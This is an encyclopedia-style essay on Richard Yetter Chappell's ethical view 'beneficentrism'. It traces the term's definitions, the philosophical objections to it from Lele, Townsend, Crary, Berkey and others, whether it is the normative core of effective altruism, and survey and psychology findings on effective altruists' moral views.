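# Beneficentrism: Richard Yetter Chappell's proposed ethical core of effective altruism

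## What beneficentrism says and where the term came from

Beneficentrism is the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be one of a person's central projects in life, though not the only one. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and lead editor of an online textbook on utilitarianism, coined the word in 2021. He calls his own outlook broadly utilitarian, but he intended the word to describe a position that people who reject utilitarianism could also hold. He thinks every decent moral view should include it.

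The general welfare is the well-being of everyone, regardless of who or where they are. Beneficence means doing good for others by improving their well-being. Philosophers distinguish it from benevolence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* uses to mean the character trait of being disposed to do such good. A beneficentrist puts beneficence at the centre of morality and leaves open what else belongs there.

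Utilitarianism, from which Chappell started, is the theory that one ought to do whatever produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. *Types of utilitarianism*, a chapter of the textbook he edits, lists four elements:

- consequentialism: what ultimately matters is how good the outcome is
- welfarism: the well-being of individuals alone settles how good an outcome is
- impartiality: equal interests get the same weight, whoever has them
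- aggregation: benefits to different people add up, so that a given benefit to each of five people counts for five times as much as the same benefit to one

Most of the dispute over utilitarianism concerns what it leaves out. Utilitarians reject deontic constraints, which are moral bars on certain acts, such as killing, even when those acts would produce more good. In its usual, maximizing form, utilitarianism also rules out prerogatives, which are permissions to favour oneself or one's own people over the greater good. Because this form counts only the best available act as right, it also leaves no way to do more than one's duty. It therefore rules out supererogatory acts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) explains as morally good acts that are not strictly required.

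Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them, and the movement that has grown around it. Utilitarians are heavily over-represented in EA. Chappell considers beneficentrism EA's underlying philosophy.

### Two definitions, five months apart

The word "beneficentrism" first appeared on 3 December 2021 in a post on Chappell's blog Philosophy, et cetera. He wrote that philosophers naturally argue about constraints and demandingness, but that almost all the practical implications of utilitarianism come from the much weaker claim that it is really important to help others. He wanted a snappy name for that claim. His full definition in *Beneficentrism* (2021) was the view that "promoting the general welfare is deeply important".

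Chappell published the better-known version, *Beneficentrism* (Chappell, 2022), on his newer blog, Good Thoughts, on 8 May 2022. He later cites this version, which makes the term look newer than it is. In it, he kept the first definition and added that promoting the general welfare "should be amongst one's central life projects". He also specified in the opening paragraph that he meant the welfare of others "however distant or different from us they may be".

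The words about distance change little. "General welfare" already covered strangers, and in the 2021 post Chappell also asked why non-utilitarians do not give more weight to impartial beneficence. The words about life projects change more. Somebody could accept the 2021 definition, agree that preventing malaria is deeply important, and leave the matter to governments and rich donors. That person would have a correct belief about what matters and nothing to do on Monday. The 2022 definition is partly a claim about how to live, and it closes this gap. (Chappell has not always insisted on it. In an interview, Chappell (2025), in *Why Philosophy?*, glossed the view as "the central importance of promoting overall well-being", with no mention of projects.)

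### What the definition commits one to

Beneficentrism holds that welfare matters greatly. It differs most clearly from utilitarianism in allowing that other things may matter too. Chappell (2023) writes in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that utilitarians take beneficentrism to be the whole of fundamental morality, while everyone else can combine it with other virtues, prerogatives and duties. His shorthand for the view is utilitarianism without the controversial bits.

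In explaining both definitions, Chappell says that "the numbers count", a phrase that appears in neither. This rules out the view, held by some philosophers who reject aggregation, that helping millions is no more important in itself than helping one. *Near utilitarian alternatives*, another chapter of the textbook, singles out such theories as the ones that differ from utilitarianism in practice. It is less clear how much aggregation a beneficentrist must accept. Someone could believe that no number of mild headaches outweighs a single life and still think it far more important to save a thousand lives than ten. Chappell's wording seems to allow this.

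Finally, helping is a project, and Chappell sets no threshold at which a duty to help has been met. Philosophers have long failed to agree on one. Kant thought that everyone must help others according to their means, but that nobody can say in the abstract how far this duty extends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume and Mill give no precise answer either. Chappell avoids the question by making a claim about fittingness rather than obligation, as he explained in 2021: people should care about what is important, so if the general welfare is important, they should care about it.

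Chappell's 2023 paper suggests how to read the word "should" in the 2022 definition. Among acts that all go beyond duty, he argues, some are better than others, and a rational person has reason to pick the best, but others have no standing to blame someone for picking the second best. This is close to what philosophers call a scalar view, on which acts are better or worse by degrees. The textbook illustrates it with Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. A maximizer calls saving the 999 wrong. A satisficer, who asks only for enough good, calls both rescues right and so risks overlooking the difference between them. On the scalar view, saving 999 people rather than nobody is an enormous improvement, and saving 1,000 rather than 999 is a small further one. Chappell does not build a minimum into the view, though he thinks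 it may be reasonable to criticize a comparatively wealthy person who gives nothing.

### What one may add, and the limit

Chappell lets a beneficentrist accept any of the following:

- Deontic constraints. Someone who would never kill one person to save five can still try to help people effectively by permissible means.
- Other values. Wild nature, beauty or equality may be good in themselves, apart from anyone's well-being.
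- Partiality. One may give extra weight to family, friends and oneself.
- Priority to the worse off. A benefit of a given size may matter more when it goes to someone who has less.

Additional values must not "implausibly swamp" the importance of welfare. In 2021 Chappell applied this limit only to other values, but the textbook extends it to partiality and the other ways of weighting people's interests. In the textbook's examples, an environmentalist who thinks woodlands are valuable in themselves stays within the limit as long as she saves people before trees in a wildfire. An environmentalist who ranks nature above the well-being of all sentient beings falls outside it, as does an egoist, who counts only his own welfare.

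The proviso gives no ratio between these extremes, so much depends on how one reads "implausibly". A reader of the original post raised another difficulty, which is that time and energy are limited, so other values might crowd out beneficence even if nobody thinks they outrank it. His example was the many people who care more about harm done by oppressors than about harm done by accident. Such a person may agree that malaria matters but never get round to doing anything about it. The 2022 wording handles this case better than the proviso does, because promoting welfare is not one of this person's central projects, however important they think welfare is.

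### How central is "central"?

The new wording soon drew questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A user named Pablo had shared the post there by 9 May 2022, when Chappell introduced his blog to the forum in *New substack on utilitarian ethics* (Chappell, 2022). One commenter, sympathetic to the project, asked what it takes to make something a central life project, and whether it would be enough to take the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give away a share of one's income, or to volunteer for half an hour a week. He also doubted that a beneficentrist should be free to hold any view about partiality, because he considered extending concern to strangers, animals and future people a core tenet of effective altruism.

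Chappell replied that "central life project" is deliberately vague and best understood in scalar terms, "the more, the better". He could not say precisely where the line falls, and he did not want to draw attention to a minimum because nobody should aim for it. He agreed with the commenter about partiality. He said that beneficence itself should be impartial, and that he had meant a person can combine a moderate amount of it with strong partiality elsewhere in life, for instance as a parent. He conceded that the post had not made this clear.

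The reply about partiality usefully narrows the view. A mother who spends most of her money on her children and gives a tenth of it wherever it helps most can be a beneficentrist. If she gives that tenth to her own town because its residents matter more to her, that gift is also partial, however generous. Priority to the worse off fits less neatly, because it changes how much weight beneficence gives to benefits for different people. It is impartial only in the looser sense that the extra weight goes to whoever is worst off, regardless of who they are.

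The reply about vagueness makes it hard to say who fails to live by the view, because it treats any amount of helping as a step in the right direction and no amount as too little. In Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025), the journalist Matt Yglesias accepts this. He reads beneficentrism as the claim that trying to help others, including those very different or distant from ourselves, is one very important thing in life. He thinks this removes 95 percent of what trips people up about utilitarianism. His answer to how much one should do is "Probably more than you are doing." That is probably sound advice for most well-off readers, but as a definition it leaves them to decide much of what the view requires.

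### Neighbouring views and rival names

Several people on the forum disliked the label. One called it opaque and proposed "Helping other peopleism". But another commenter thought it suited its likely audience, philosophers who reject effective altruism because they believe it would commit them to utilitarianism. Pablo also disliked the name and worried that others who disliked it would take the idea less seriously.

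One commenter noted that "welfarism" would have been a natural choice, but that word already refers to the view that only well-being makes an outcome good. A beneficentrist can think other things make an outcome good too. Welfarists can also hold that they have no particular reason to spend their own lives improving outcomes, which beneficentrism rules out.

The term "benetarianism" is older than "beneficentrism." Pablo recalled that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, had suggested it many years earlier for the same view or a similar one. "Benetarian" was also among the candidates in late 2011, when MacAskill and others were choosing a name for the organization that became the Centre for Effective Altruism.

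The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects a principle she calls "constrained utilitarianism", on which the demands of beneficence always create duties to aid unless a prerogative outweighs them. In *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, Chappell replies that he prefers the term "beneficentrism", since the idea doesn't appeal only to utilitarians. But the terms are not quite interchangeable, because Unruh's principle is about duties, and Chappell said when he introduced his term that he was not making a claim about duties.

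The idea closest to beneficentrism is scope-sensitive ethics, which Richard Ngo proposed on the same forum in January 2021, eleven months before Chappell's first post. *Scope-sensitive ethics* (Ngo, 2021) tentatively defines it as endorsing actions that can be expected to bring more of what is intuitively valuable in individual lives, or less of what is bad, and tending to endorse them much more strongly when the effects are much larger. Like Chappell, Ngo wanted to keep the intuition behind utilitarianism without its formal commitments, allowed other values and constraints, and deliberately left the idea vague.

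Ngo describes scope-sensitivity as a pattern in what someone endorses, which comes in degrees, whereas Chappell's 2022 definition concerns what a person does with part of her life. Ngo saw a risk that people might call themselves scope-sensitive and then add so many constraints that they never have to act on it. He hoped to contain the problem by separating scope-sensitivity in principle, which extends to far-fetched thought experiments, from scope-sensitivity in practice, which is about realistic choices. Someone who follows the rule "try to save the world, if it's in danger" may be nearly as scope-sensitive in practice as a utilitarian, even if she also refuses to lie.

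### The soup kitchen

Rob Bensinger made a similar complaint about beneficentrism on Twitter. He said the definition needs something about maximizing, because someone who gives 20 minutes to a soup kitchen could say that they are promoting the general welfare.

This is a fair objection to the 2021 wording, since the volunteer can sincerely agree that the general welfare is deeply important and point to the 20 minutes as evidence. The 2022 wording does better, because 20 minutes of volunteering is nobody's central life project. But suppose the volunteer comes every evening for thirty years to a kitchen that has more helpers than it needs, while another charity across town turns people away for lack of staff. Her project is clearly central to her life, but it still lacks something that more hours would not add.

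Bensinger is right that the one-sentence definition has a gap. Whether "maximizing" fills it depends on what one is supposed to maximize. Maximizing the total good one does with one's life would bring back the demandingness that Chappell set out to avoid. It is much less demanding to maximize the good done with whatever time and money one has decided to give, and Chappell accepts something like this in his account of effective altruism. His reason for treating the two differently is that giving more requires a greater sacrifice, which is a natural excuse for not doing it, while aiming the same gift better usually requires little sacrifice. One forum user suggested "soft welfare-maximisation", where "soft" means subject to constraints, but this doesn't by itself specify which kind of maximizing is meant.

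The commenter who had asked about central projects suggested that someone who gives 1 percent of their income to The Humane League, an animal charity, may do more for the general welfare than someone who gives 10 percent to the charities most people think of first. His figures are only illustrative, but if he is right, "the more, the better" has to refer to the good done as well as to the effort made.

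"Scope-sensitive" would be a better addition than "maximizing", and Chappell has since used the term himself. In *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics* (2024), he imagines a person whose central virtue is "scope-sensitive impartial benevolence". By that standard, the 20 minutes in the soup kitchen were well spent, but they would have been better spent elsewhere if they could have helped many more people.

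## Does every decent moral view have to accept it?

In *Beneficentrism*, Chappell called his view "impossible to deny while retaining basic moral decency" and invited devil's advocates to comment. He still held this position in 2025, when he told an interviewer that the view ought to lie at the heart of any decent moral outlook, however pluralistic. He is claiming both that the view is true and that nobody decent could reject it. The second claim needs more support, because people can be wrong about ethics without being indecent.

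His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The welfare of others, whoever they are, is deeply important.
2. People should care about what is important, whether or not they have an obligation to act on it.
3. So promoting the general welfare should be among a person's central projects.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. Most people care a great deal that no asteroid hits the Earth, yet they reasonably do nothing because nothing they could do would help. Chappell fills this gap with an empirical claim, which he credits to the philosopher Peter Singer and other effective altruists, that people can very easily do extraordinary amounts of good, for example by giving 10 percent of their income to the most effective charities. This makes the argument much stronger for well-off readers, but for a subsistence farmer both premises could be true and the conclusion false.

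### Strangers and the people one knows

Amod Lele, who writes the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, took up a later invitation from Chappell to disagree with him. In a 2024 post, Lele defends a fairly strong form of partiality. He thinks people must promote the welfare of those they deal with directly, such as family, friends, co-workers, fellow members of an organization and perhaps neighbours. He considers helping anyone outside that circle supererogatory. He also thinks people have duties not to harm strangers in certain ways, but he does not think harm and benefit are symmetrical.

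Taken literally, none of this contradicts the first premise, since Lele is talking about what people owe and Chappell about what matters. Partiality alone doesn't contradict it either. In the Marginal Revolution excerpt, Yglesias lets people care more about their fellow citizens than about foreigners, as long as they care somewhat about everyone. The conflict appears when Lele turns to what people should do once they have met their obligations. His examples of good options include making art for connoisseurs, meditating, taking care of one's family and promoting the general welfare. He says that how much a person should devote to the general welfare depends on her own flourishing, in light of her cares and aims. So the weight she should give to a stranger's malaria depends on how well helping strangers fits into her life, which is hard to reconcile with the stranger's welfare being deeply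 important in its own right.

One of Chappell's thought experiments challenges Lele's view, though he aimed it at the philosopher David Wiggins. Wiggins holds that most duties of beneficence arise from the helper's history, identity and existing commitments, such as a commitment to music. In *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, Chappell imagines a woman whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. She lifts her finger without pressing the button, and explains that the rescue would not have advanced the cause of music. Chappell thinks this would be plainly indecent. He then adds a second button that supports the arts, and stipulates that only whichever button she presses first will work. Some people may now think she is free to choose the arts over one life. But if the lifeguard button would instead avert a genocide, choosing the arts is indecent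 again.

So strangers count, and they count for more when more of them are in danger. But the lifeguard case doesn't show that helping them should be a central life project, because pressing a button requires no sacrifice. According to the philosopher Garrett Cullity, moral common sense requires people to help others until doing so significantly reduces their own welfare, after which helping is optional. Cullity adds that an appeal to common sense is not a strong defence by itself. Still, plenty of decent people seem to hold something like this view. They would all press the button, but few of them organize much of their lives around strangers.

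Mary Townsend argues in The Bulwark's *Effective Altruism Is a Short Circuit* (2023) that putting poor people far away, or people who will live long after us, ahead of those nearby is a form of "theoretical-fanaticism", which places winning the intellectual argument above what happens to human beings. She wrote it after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's best-known figures. She also objects to what giving from a distance does to the giver. In her view, someone who has bought a mosquito net for a person on another continent can walk past a homeless man without looking at him, having purchased "the carbon offset credits of the heart". Townsend doubts that donors know what their gifts do, since some recipients have used the nets for fishing. She prefers the example of a servant girl in Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*,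 who saves an abandoned child when everyone tells her to walk away.

In *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics*, Chappell replies that distant people are people too. Anyone who cares about all human beings, and who learns that money often does more for the distant poor, will put them first for ordinary humane reasons. He had already argued in *Overriding Virtue* (2019) that, within the domain of beneficence, there is more reason to save many people far away than a few nearby, all else equal. He also turns Townsend's charge against someone who helps the homeless man rather than children dying of malaria because he is the one she can see. Chappell thinks she is indulging her own feelings at the children's expense.

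Another reply, *The Bulwark's Article on Effective Altruism Is a Short Circuit*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that fanaticism depends on what people will do for the things they value, and that our duties to a person do not shrink as her plane flies away. The plane example is a good answer to Townsend but not to Lele, because the flight changes how far away she is, not whether she is a friend or a stranger.

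Townsend's point about character is stronger. A person who does all her good by bank transfer might well stop noticing the people around her, and a beneficentrist should worry about that. But this is a reason to look at the homeless man too, and it doesn't change how much the children matter. If enough nets are used for fishing, that is a reason to fund something else.

### Could a benevolent person be ill-willed?

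As a more general defence, Chappell proposes in the same post that hostility towards a moral view is warranted only if the view is ill-willed or unreasonable. He applies this test to his imagined champion of impartial benevolence, a virtue ethicist (someone who thinks about morality in terms of good character). She would be committed to the principles of effective altruism, and she seems neither ill-willed nor unreasonable. If benevolence were her only virtue, she would in effect be a utilitarian.

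One reader objected that utilitarianism, combined with ordinary human bad judgement, can lead people to do appalling things. Chappell accepted this as a reason to be careful in communicating the view, but not as a reason to find the view itself appalling. Another reader said that people may judge an attractive principle by its implications. Utilitarianism seems to imply that a sadist could do good by torturing everyone in the world, if he enjoyed it enough. Chappell answered that this counts only against the version of utilitarianism on which pleasure is what makes a life go well. A beneficentrist can answer more simply by accepting a constraint against torture.

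If Chappell's virtue ethicist passes the test, then a decent person can be a beneficentrist, which is a useful reply to Townsend, but it doesn't follow that a decent person must be one. Lele seems to pass the same test. He recognizes duties to the people around him and not to harm anyone else, and he thinks promoting the general welfare is a good thing to do. Chappell believes an ideally virtuous person would obviously be an effective altruist. He may be right, but a person can fall well short of ideal virtue and still be decent.

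### Guidance without blame

Chappell's second premise doesn't depend on how much people owe strangers. In the 2025 interview, he found it striking that some people go from believing they have no obligation to do the most good to concluding that they have no reason to do more good rather than less.

For this to work, a person must sometimes have sufficient moral reason to do something she is free not to do. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman defends this possibility in *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes* (2015). She defines a moral mistake as something a person should not do, all things considered, for moral reasons. She argues that some moral mistakes are not wrong, because sometimes a person should take an option that goes beyond her duty. For instance, a woman with $200 to give away, which she owes to nobody, might know of two charities and pick, for no particular reason, the one that will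 do a tenth as much good. Her choice would be a moral mistake even though it was generous.

Lele doubts that Chappell can keep blame out of beneficentrism. He objects to Chappell's claims that focusing on what is permissible "encourages moral laxity" and that people should not aim to be minimally permissible. Lele thinks people should aim for exactly that, so they can get on with the rest of their lives. He argues that calling someone lax means something is morally wrong with them, which isn't true of a person who smokes a pack a day or rides a motorbike without a helmet. He concludes that Chappell doesn't really believe doing the minimum is permissible.

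Lele's diagnosis is partly right. "Lax" is a criticism, and so is "indecent", which Chappell uses freely. It's difficult to tell people that they cannot deny a view and remain decent while assuring them that you aren't censuring them. But Chappell could drop both words and keep the premise. The woman with the $200 is mistaken about the good of others, as the smoker is about her own good. The woman's mistake is a moral one because it affects other people, but nobody has to blame her for it.

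His other objection is harder to answer, because it concerns what it's like to live with such a view. Lele says people already live in a world full of guilt, in which charities, activists, employers and relatives keep asking for more, and giving more rarely stops the requests. He thinks this weighs more heavily on women, who are expected to feel such obligations more than men are. A good life, he argues, therefore requires being able to say that one has done enough. Otherwise a person loses the clear conscience that self-respect depends on.

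Chappell's "the more, the better" doesn't supply such a point. He can say that reasons to do more needn't make anyone feel guilty, which is logically true but may not comfort someone prone to guilt. A reader of Lele's blog described a different way to avoid guilt, from Mahāyāna Buddhism. As the reader explained it, people in that tradition cultivate an intention to benefit everyone. Because nobody could fully carry out that intention, falling short is no cause for guilt, and people do what they can. Lele replied that he disagrees with some of the tradition's universalist commitments. Someone who shares his worry could also adopt a fixed rule, such as giving 10 percent, and stop thinking about it. Beneficentrism doesn't forbid her to be content with that.

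Chappell and Lele nearly agree on how much to give. Chappell told Lele that people would do well, morally speaking, to dedicate at least 10 percent of their efforts or resources to doing as much good as possible by permissible means. He was not much interested in whether this was a duty or went beyond duty. Lele found little to object to and allowed that the right share might be 10 percent or more. However, he meant a share of what remains after people have met their obligations, which may be very little for someone with small children and a sick parent. He also didn't say that the money should go wherever it does the most good.

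The remaining dispute is mostly theoretical for a reader who already gives 10 percent. It matters much more for someone who has met her obligations to those around her, gives nothing to strangers and is quite happy. Chappell would say she is missing something important. Lele would have to ask whether giving would make her own life better, and if it wouldn't, he has no further argument for it.

### If justice comes first

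Other critics accept demanding duties but think justice takes priority over beneficence. Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, traces this assumption through much of contemporary political philosophy. John Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions, and Pablo Gilabert thinks any adequate account of justice must explain why the demands of justice normally override competing considerations. Chappell gives the example of someone who thinks Americans should protect their compatriots from racism before they protect Nigerians from malaria, even if fighting malaria would do more for people's well-being.

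As a compromise, Chappell suggests that such people meet their special obligations first and then help others as effectively as they can. He compares the duty to resist local injustice to a parent's duty to care for her children. On these terms, he sees no obvious reason for advocates of social justice to oppose effective altruism.

The compromise assumes, as Chappell says openly, that the obligations are limited and not excessively demanding. Many campaigners would reject that assumption. If a person thinks she must fight racism for as long as it exists, she may never be free to turn to beneficence. The compromise also won't satisfy people who think the global poor are victims of injustice, because they would regard aid as a debt and object to classing it as beneficence, though they may well want to send the same money to the same places. Utilitarians will dislike the compromise because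 they see no reason to put justice first when beneficence would do more good. Chappell finds the utilitarian view appealing but says he can't settle the matter.

Barrett's arguments help him here. One common reason for ranking justice higher is that the state may enforce duties of justice but not duties of beneficence. Barrett replies that it seems wrong to force anyone to divide gifts fairly among a group of children, even though this is a duty of justice. It seems fine to force a bystander to rescue one of those children from a shallow pond, which is a standard example of beneficence. Whether force is justified depends on how much is at stake. Another suggested reason is that beneficence presupposes justice, because people can only be generous with what is rightfully theirs. Barrett imagines hacking into a billionaire's account and giving the price of a yacht to effective charities. This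 may be unjust and wrong, but it would be odd to deny that it is beneficent.

Barrett is writing about institutions, where he thinks the stakes of beneficence are often extremely high, so his conclusions don't automatically apply to how individuals should spend their free time. But he does show that calling something a matter of justice doesn't by itself settle how much weight it should get, so the claim that justice comes first doesn't imply that beneficence hardly matters.

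The philosopher Alice Crary would reject the compromise on any terms. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she argues that consequentialists make assumptions about knowledge that limit what values can be like, and that effective altruists have tended to take as their core value the kind of well-being that welfare economists can measure. If she is right, giving justice priority would not fix the underlying problem. But she seems to object mainly to effective altruism's method. In a public debate on *Open to Debate* (2024), she said that effective altruism should be abandoned, but granted that its advocates are right about the desperate misery and injustice in the world. Someone could agree with both statements and still be a beneficentrist if they had another way of helping in mind.

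### A project of one's own

In *Questioning Beneficence*, a debate book published by Routledge, Chappell, Sam Arnold, Jason Brennan and Ryan Davis each chose three questions and wrote an essay on each, and the others responded. Chappell's first question was how important beneficence is. He argues that effective altruists are right to count reasons to do good among the strongest moral reasons. He also claims that, to a first approximation, one can tell how morally good a person is just by how much she does, or wants to do, to improve global well-being.

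This goes far beyond what the definition of beneficentrism requires, and it makes the view harder for non-utilitarians to accept. A man might spend thirty years caring for his disabled brother, be honest and kind to everyone he meets, and never think about people abroad. By Chappell's measure, he would be a fairly mediocre person. A partialist would think the measure is wrong, and so would most people who have met someone like him.

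Davis, a political scientist who writes about the value of autonomy, prompted Chappell to write on whether effective altruism can be part of a meaningful moral life. Davis had earlier distinguished three answers to the question of what people owe distant strangers, in *The Moral Status of Beneficence* (2023). On the demanding answer, people owe so much that meeting the requirement may undermine other values that come with living a life of one's own. On the moderate answer, which is popular among philosophers, they owe a limited amount that leaves room for those values. On the minimalist answer, which Davis sketches, nobody is obliged to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken on that obligation. He argues that moral intuitions are poor evidence on this question, and that without them the moderate answer is weaker than the other two.

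Minimalism is compatible with beneficentrism, although the two sound like opposites. Chappell makes no claim about obligation, and Davis thinks minimalism fits at least some prominent descriptions of effective altruism. If effective altruism is a project that people may choose to take up, it can make sense even if nobody owes anything. A beneficentrist who makes helping others one of several projects also keeps most of the room for her own life that the demanding answer might take away.

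Two difficulties remain. First, if intuitions are poor evidence about what people owe strangers, they may also be poor evidence about how much strangers matter, and Chappell's button case depends on an intuition. Second, people usually take up projects like music or teaching because they love them, whereas Chappell recommends the same project to everybody because it is important. The project can still be meaningful, since many people come to care about a cause after learning how much it matters. But some people never do, and a project they keep up only because they think they should may not add much meaning to their lives, however much good it does.

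### Which direction?

Chappell puts a more modest question to people who remain unconvinced. *Marginal Persuasion* asks whether people in general should be slightly more or slightly less impartial than they are now, and whether they should pay more or less attention to scale and cost-effectiveness. He thinks the answer to both is obviously "more", even if full-blown utilitarianism goes wrong at the extremes. He complains that prominent critics neither admit this nor argue against it. He says he once asked Crary whether she saw any moral risk in discouraging effective altruism while children die of malaria for lack of donations, and that she would not seriously engage with the thought.

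The question is harder to avoid than the original claim about decency. Lele could answer "more" without giving up anything he believes about obligation. Crary could reply, as Chappell acknowledges, that a small step in the right direction isn't always an improvement, because sometimes things have to get worse before they can get much better. If effective altruism helps preserve institutions that ought to be abolished, a little more of it might do harm. But children will still have malaria in the meantime, and anyone who argues this way has to be fairly confident of reaching the better world.

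But answering "more" doesn't make someone a beneficentrist. A person might think that people who give 1 percent of their income to help strangers should give 2 percent, and that helping strangers should remain a minor part of their lives.

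## Is it, rather than utilitarianism, the core of effective altruism?

Chappell's claim that beneficentrism underlies effective altruism is partly meant to correct critics, who often attack the movement by attacking utilitarianism. He replies in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that the project doesn't include utilitarianism's more controversial claims. In his 2025 interview, he called beneficentrism the movement's "driving normative principle".

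A principle could underlie a movement because people must accept it to take part, because members actually believe it, or because it is the best reason for what they do. These can differ. Giving blood, for example, requires no moral beliefs, though most donors probably have some, and the best reason to give may be one that few of them have thought about.

### What taking part requires

Chappell is right that effective altruism doesn't require utilitarianism. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished a thick version of effective altruism, which includes utilitarianism, from a thin one, which requires only that people use a substantial amount of their spare resources to make the world better. Brian Berkey (2021) points out in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* that if people who accept only the thin version are still effective altruists, then the thin version is effective altruism.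 Utilitarianism is a separate view that many effective altruists also hold.

Effective altruism doesn't necessarily require beneficentrism. In 2019 MacAskill defined it as the project of working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, measured impartially in well-being, and the project of acting on the results. He wanted people with many moral views to be able to endorse the definition, and it includes no claim that anyone ought to take part.

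Suppose an economist joins effective altruism because she enjoys the puzzles and the company. She compares deworming with cash transfers and gives to whichever comes out ahead, but she doesn't think helping strangers is especially important, and she would leave if she found chess more exciting. She is taking part in both of MacAskill's projects without being a beneficentrist. Freddie deBoer, in *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem*, suspects that many members are a bit like this, and doubts that most would keep the identity if effective altruism turned out to be ordinary, boring work. He has no figures, but one such member is enough to show that taking part doesn't entail beneficentrism. She also seems to pass Chappell's own test of membership in *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual* (2023), which counts anyone who adopts the project to a non-trivial extent, whatever they think of the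 movement.

A person can also live by beneficentrism without practicing effective altruism. The volunteer at the overstaffed soup kitchen has made helping others central to his life, but he hasn't looked for the best way to do it. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed adding beneficentrism to MacAskill's definition as a third, normative part, alongside the requirement of effectiveness. This would make Chappell's claim true by definition. It would also exclude the economist, though MacAskill wanted his definition to match what the community actually does.

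Berkey wants a normative core as well, but a more demanding one. He thinks effective altruists share four commitments:

- Strong interest-based reasons: people's needs and interests give others strong reasons to act.
- Cosmopolitan impartiality: everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- Evidence-based decision making: people should use the best available evidence to decide how to improve the world.
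- Unconditional obligations of beneficence: well-off people must contribute something, whether or not they want to.

Someone who added a concern for evidence to beneficentrism would have roughly the first three. Berkey adds obligations because effective altruists criticize well-off people who spend all their spare money on luxuries, as well as donors who prefer the local opera house to the global poor. He argues that they would have no grounds for this criticism if giving were optional. He considers a compromise from the philosopher Theron Pummer, who holds that it can be wrong to give to a much less effective charity when giving to the better one would be no greater sacrifice. Berkey replies that a donor who loves the opera does lose something by giving elsewhere, so the principle applies only to donors who don't much care where their money goes. He also finds it puzzling that anyone could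 belong to a social movement while thinking its values optional, and can't imagine people in the civil rights movement taking that attitude.

This is a good argument against leaving values out altogether, but a weaker one against Chappell, because a beneficentrist thinks the opera lover is making a moral mistake, in Harman's sense. She can try to persuade the opera lover of this without accusing anyone of breaking a duty. Berkey's civil rights comparison is also weaker than it looks, because segregation was a wrong that people were committing, while much of the harm effective altruists fight comes from diseases such as malaria, which nobody is inflicting.

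Crary instead locates the core in the idea that one can reach a single judgment about how to do the most good. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, she observes that two Oxford philosophers first formulated effective altruism as an application of consequentialism, but she is willing to set aside whether each member must be a consequentialist. She thinks the idea of a single judgment makes sense only if moral reflection takes place from no particular standpoint, as if from the point of view of the universe. She cites Philippa Foot against it, who held that benevolence is an end within morality and not a standard outside it for judging all moral action. Suppose a man repays a debt when the money would have done more good elsewhere. If repaying was right, then on Crary's view the result is morally best, not a morally worse one that he has an excuse for bringing about.

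A beneficentrist can accept all of that, because she already allows for ends besides welfare. But once she has paid her debts and has $1,000 to give away, she still has to compare the ways of giving it. Foot's point doesn't rule out comparisons within benevolence. Crary's further claim, that only people with a developed sensitivity to circumstances can recognize values, makes some of these comparisons harder. But it's hard to see how they could all be confused, since curing ten people of a disease is better than curing one of the same disease. Crary may well be right about where effective altruism came from, but people can continue a project after giving up the theory that inspired it.

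### What effective altruists believe

Berkey reports that 56 percent of respondents to the 2015 survey of the effective altruism community identified as utilitarians and another 13 percent as other consequentialists. Only 8 percent were deontologists (who believe in duties and constraints that don't depend on outcomes) or virtue ethicists, while 22 percent had no particular theory or didn't know the options. By comparison, about 26 percent of the philosophers in a survey of the profession accepted or leaned towards deontology and 18 percent towards virtue ethics. The community figures are more than a decade old, and the movement has grown and changed since.

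These figures neither refute nor confirm Chappell's claim. Utilitarians are beneficentrists too, so beneficentrism could be what the 56 percent have in common with the rest. But someone who chooses the label "utilitarian" may give to malaria charities because of the whole theory or because of the part that non-utilitarians also accept.

For years, psychologists studied utilitarian thinking mainly through trolley problems, which ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) objected that this method ignores the altruistic core of utilitarianism, which is impartial concern for everyone's well-being. Someone might approve of pushing a man in front of a trolley simply because they don't mind hurting people, and have no interest in helping strangers. The researchers developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale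 to measure acceptance of sacrificial harm separately from impartial concern.

*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* used the Oxford utilitarianism scale and lists its nine statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four concern instrumental harm, such as whether it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. The other five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether a person must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* explains that utilitarianism departs from common morality in both respects. Chappell separates the two in nearly the same way, keeping impartial beneficence in a less demanding form and making acceptance of instrumental harm optional.

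*Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* compared 119 effective altruists with 65 "extraordinary altruists", who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 demographically similar members of the general population. Both groups of altruists scored higher on impartial beneficence than the general population. The effective altruists also endorsed instrumental harm more strongly than either other group. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations values and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, had found that such donors endorse impartial beneficence but not instrumental harm.

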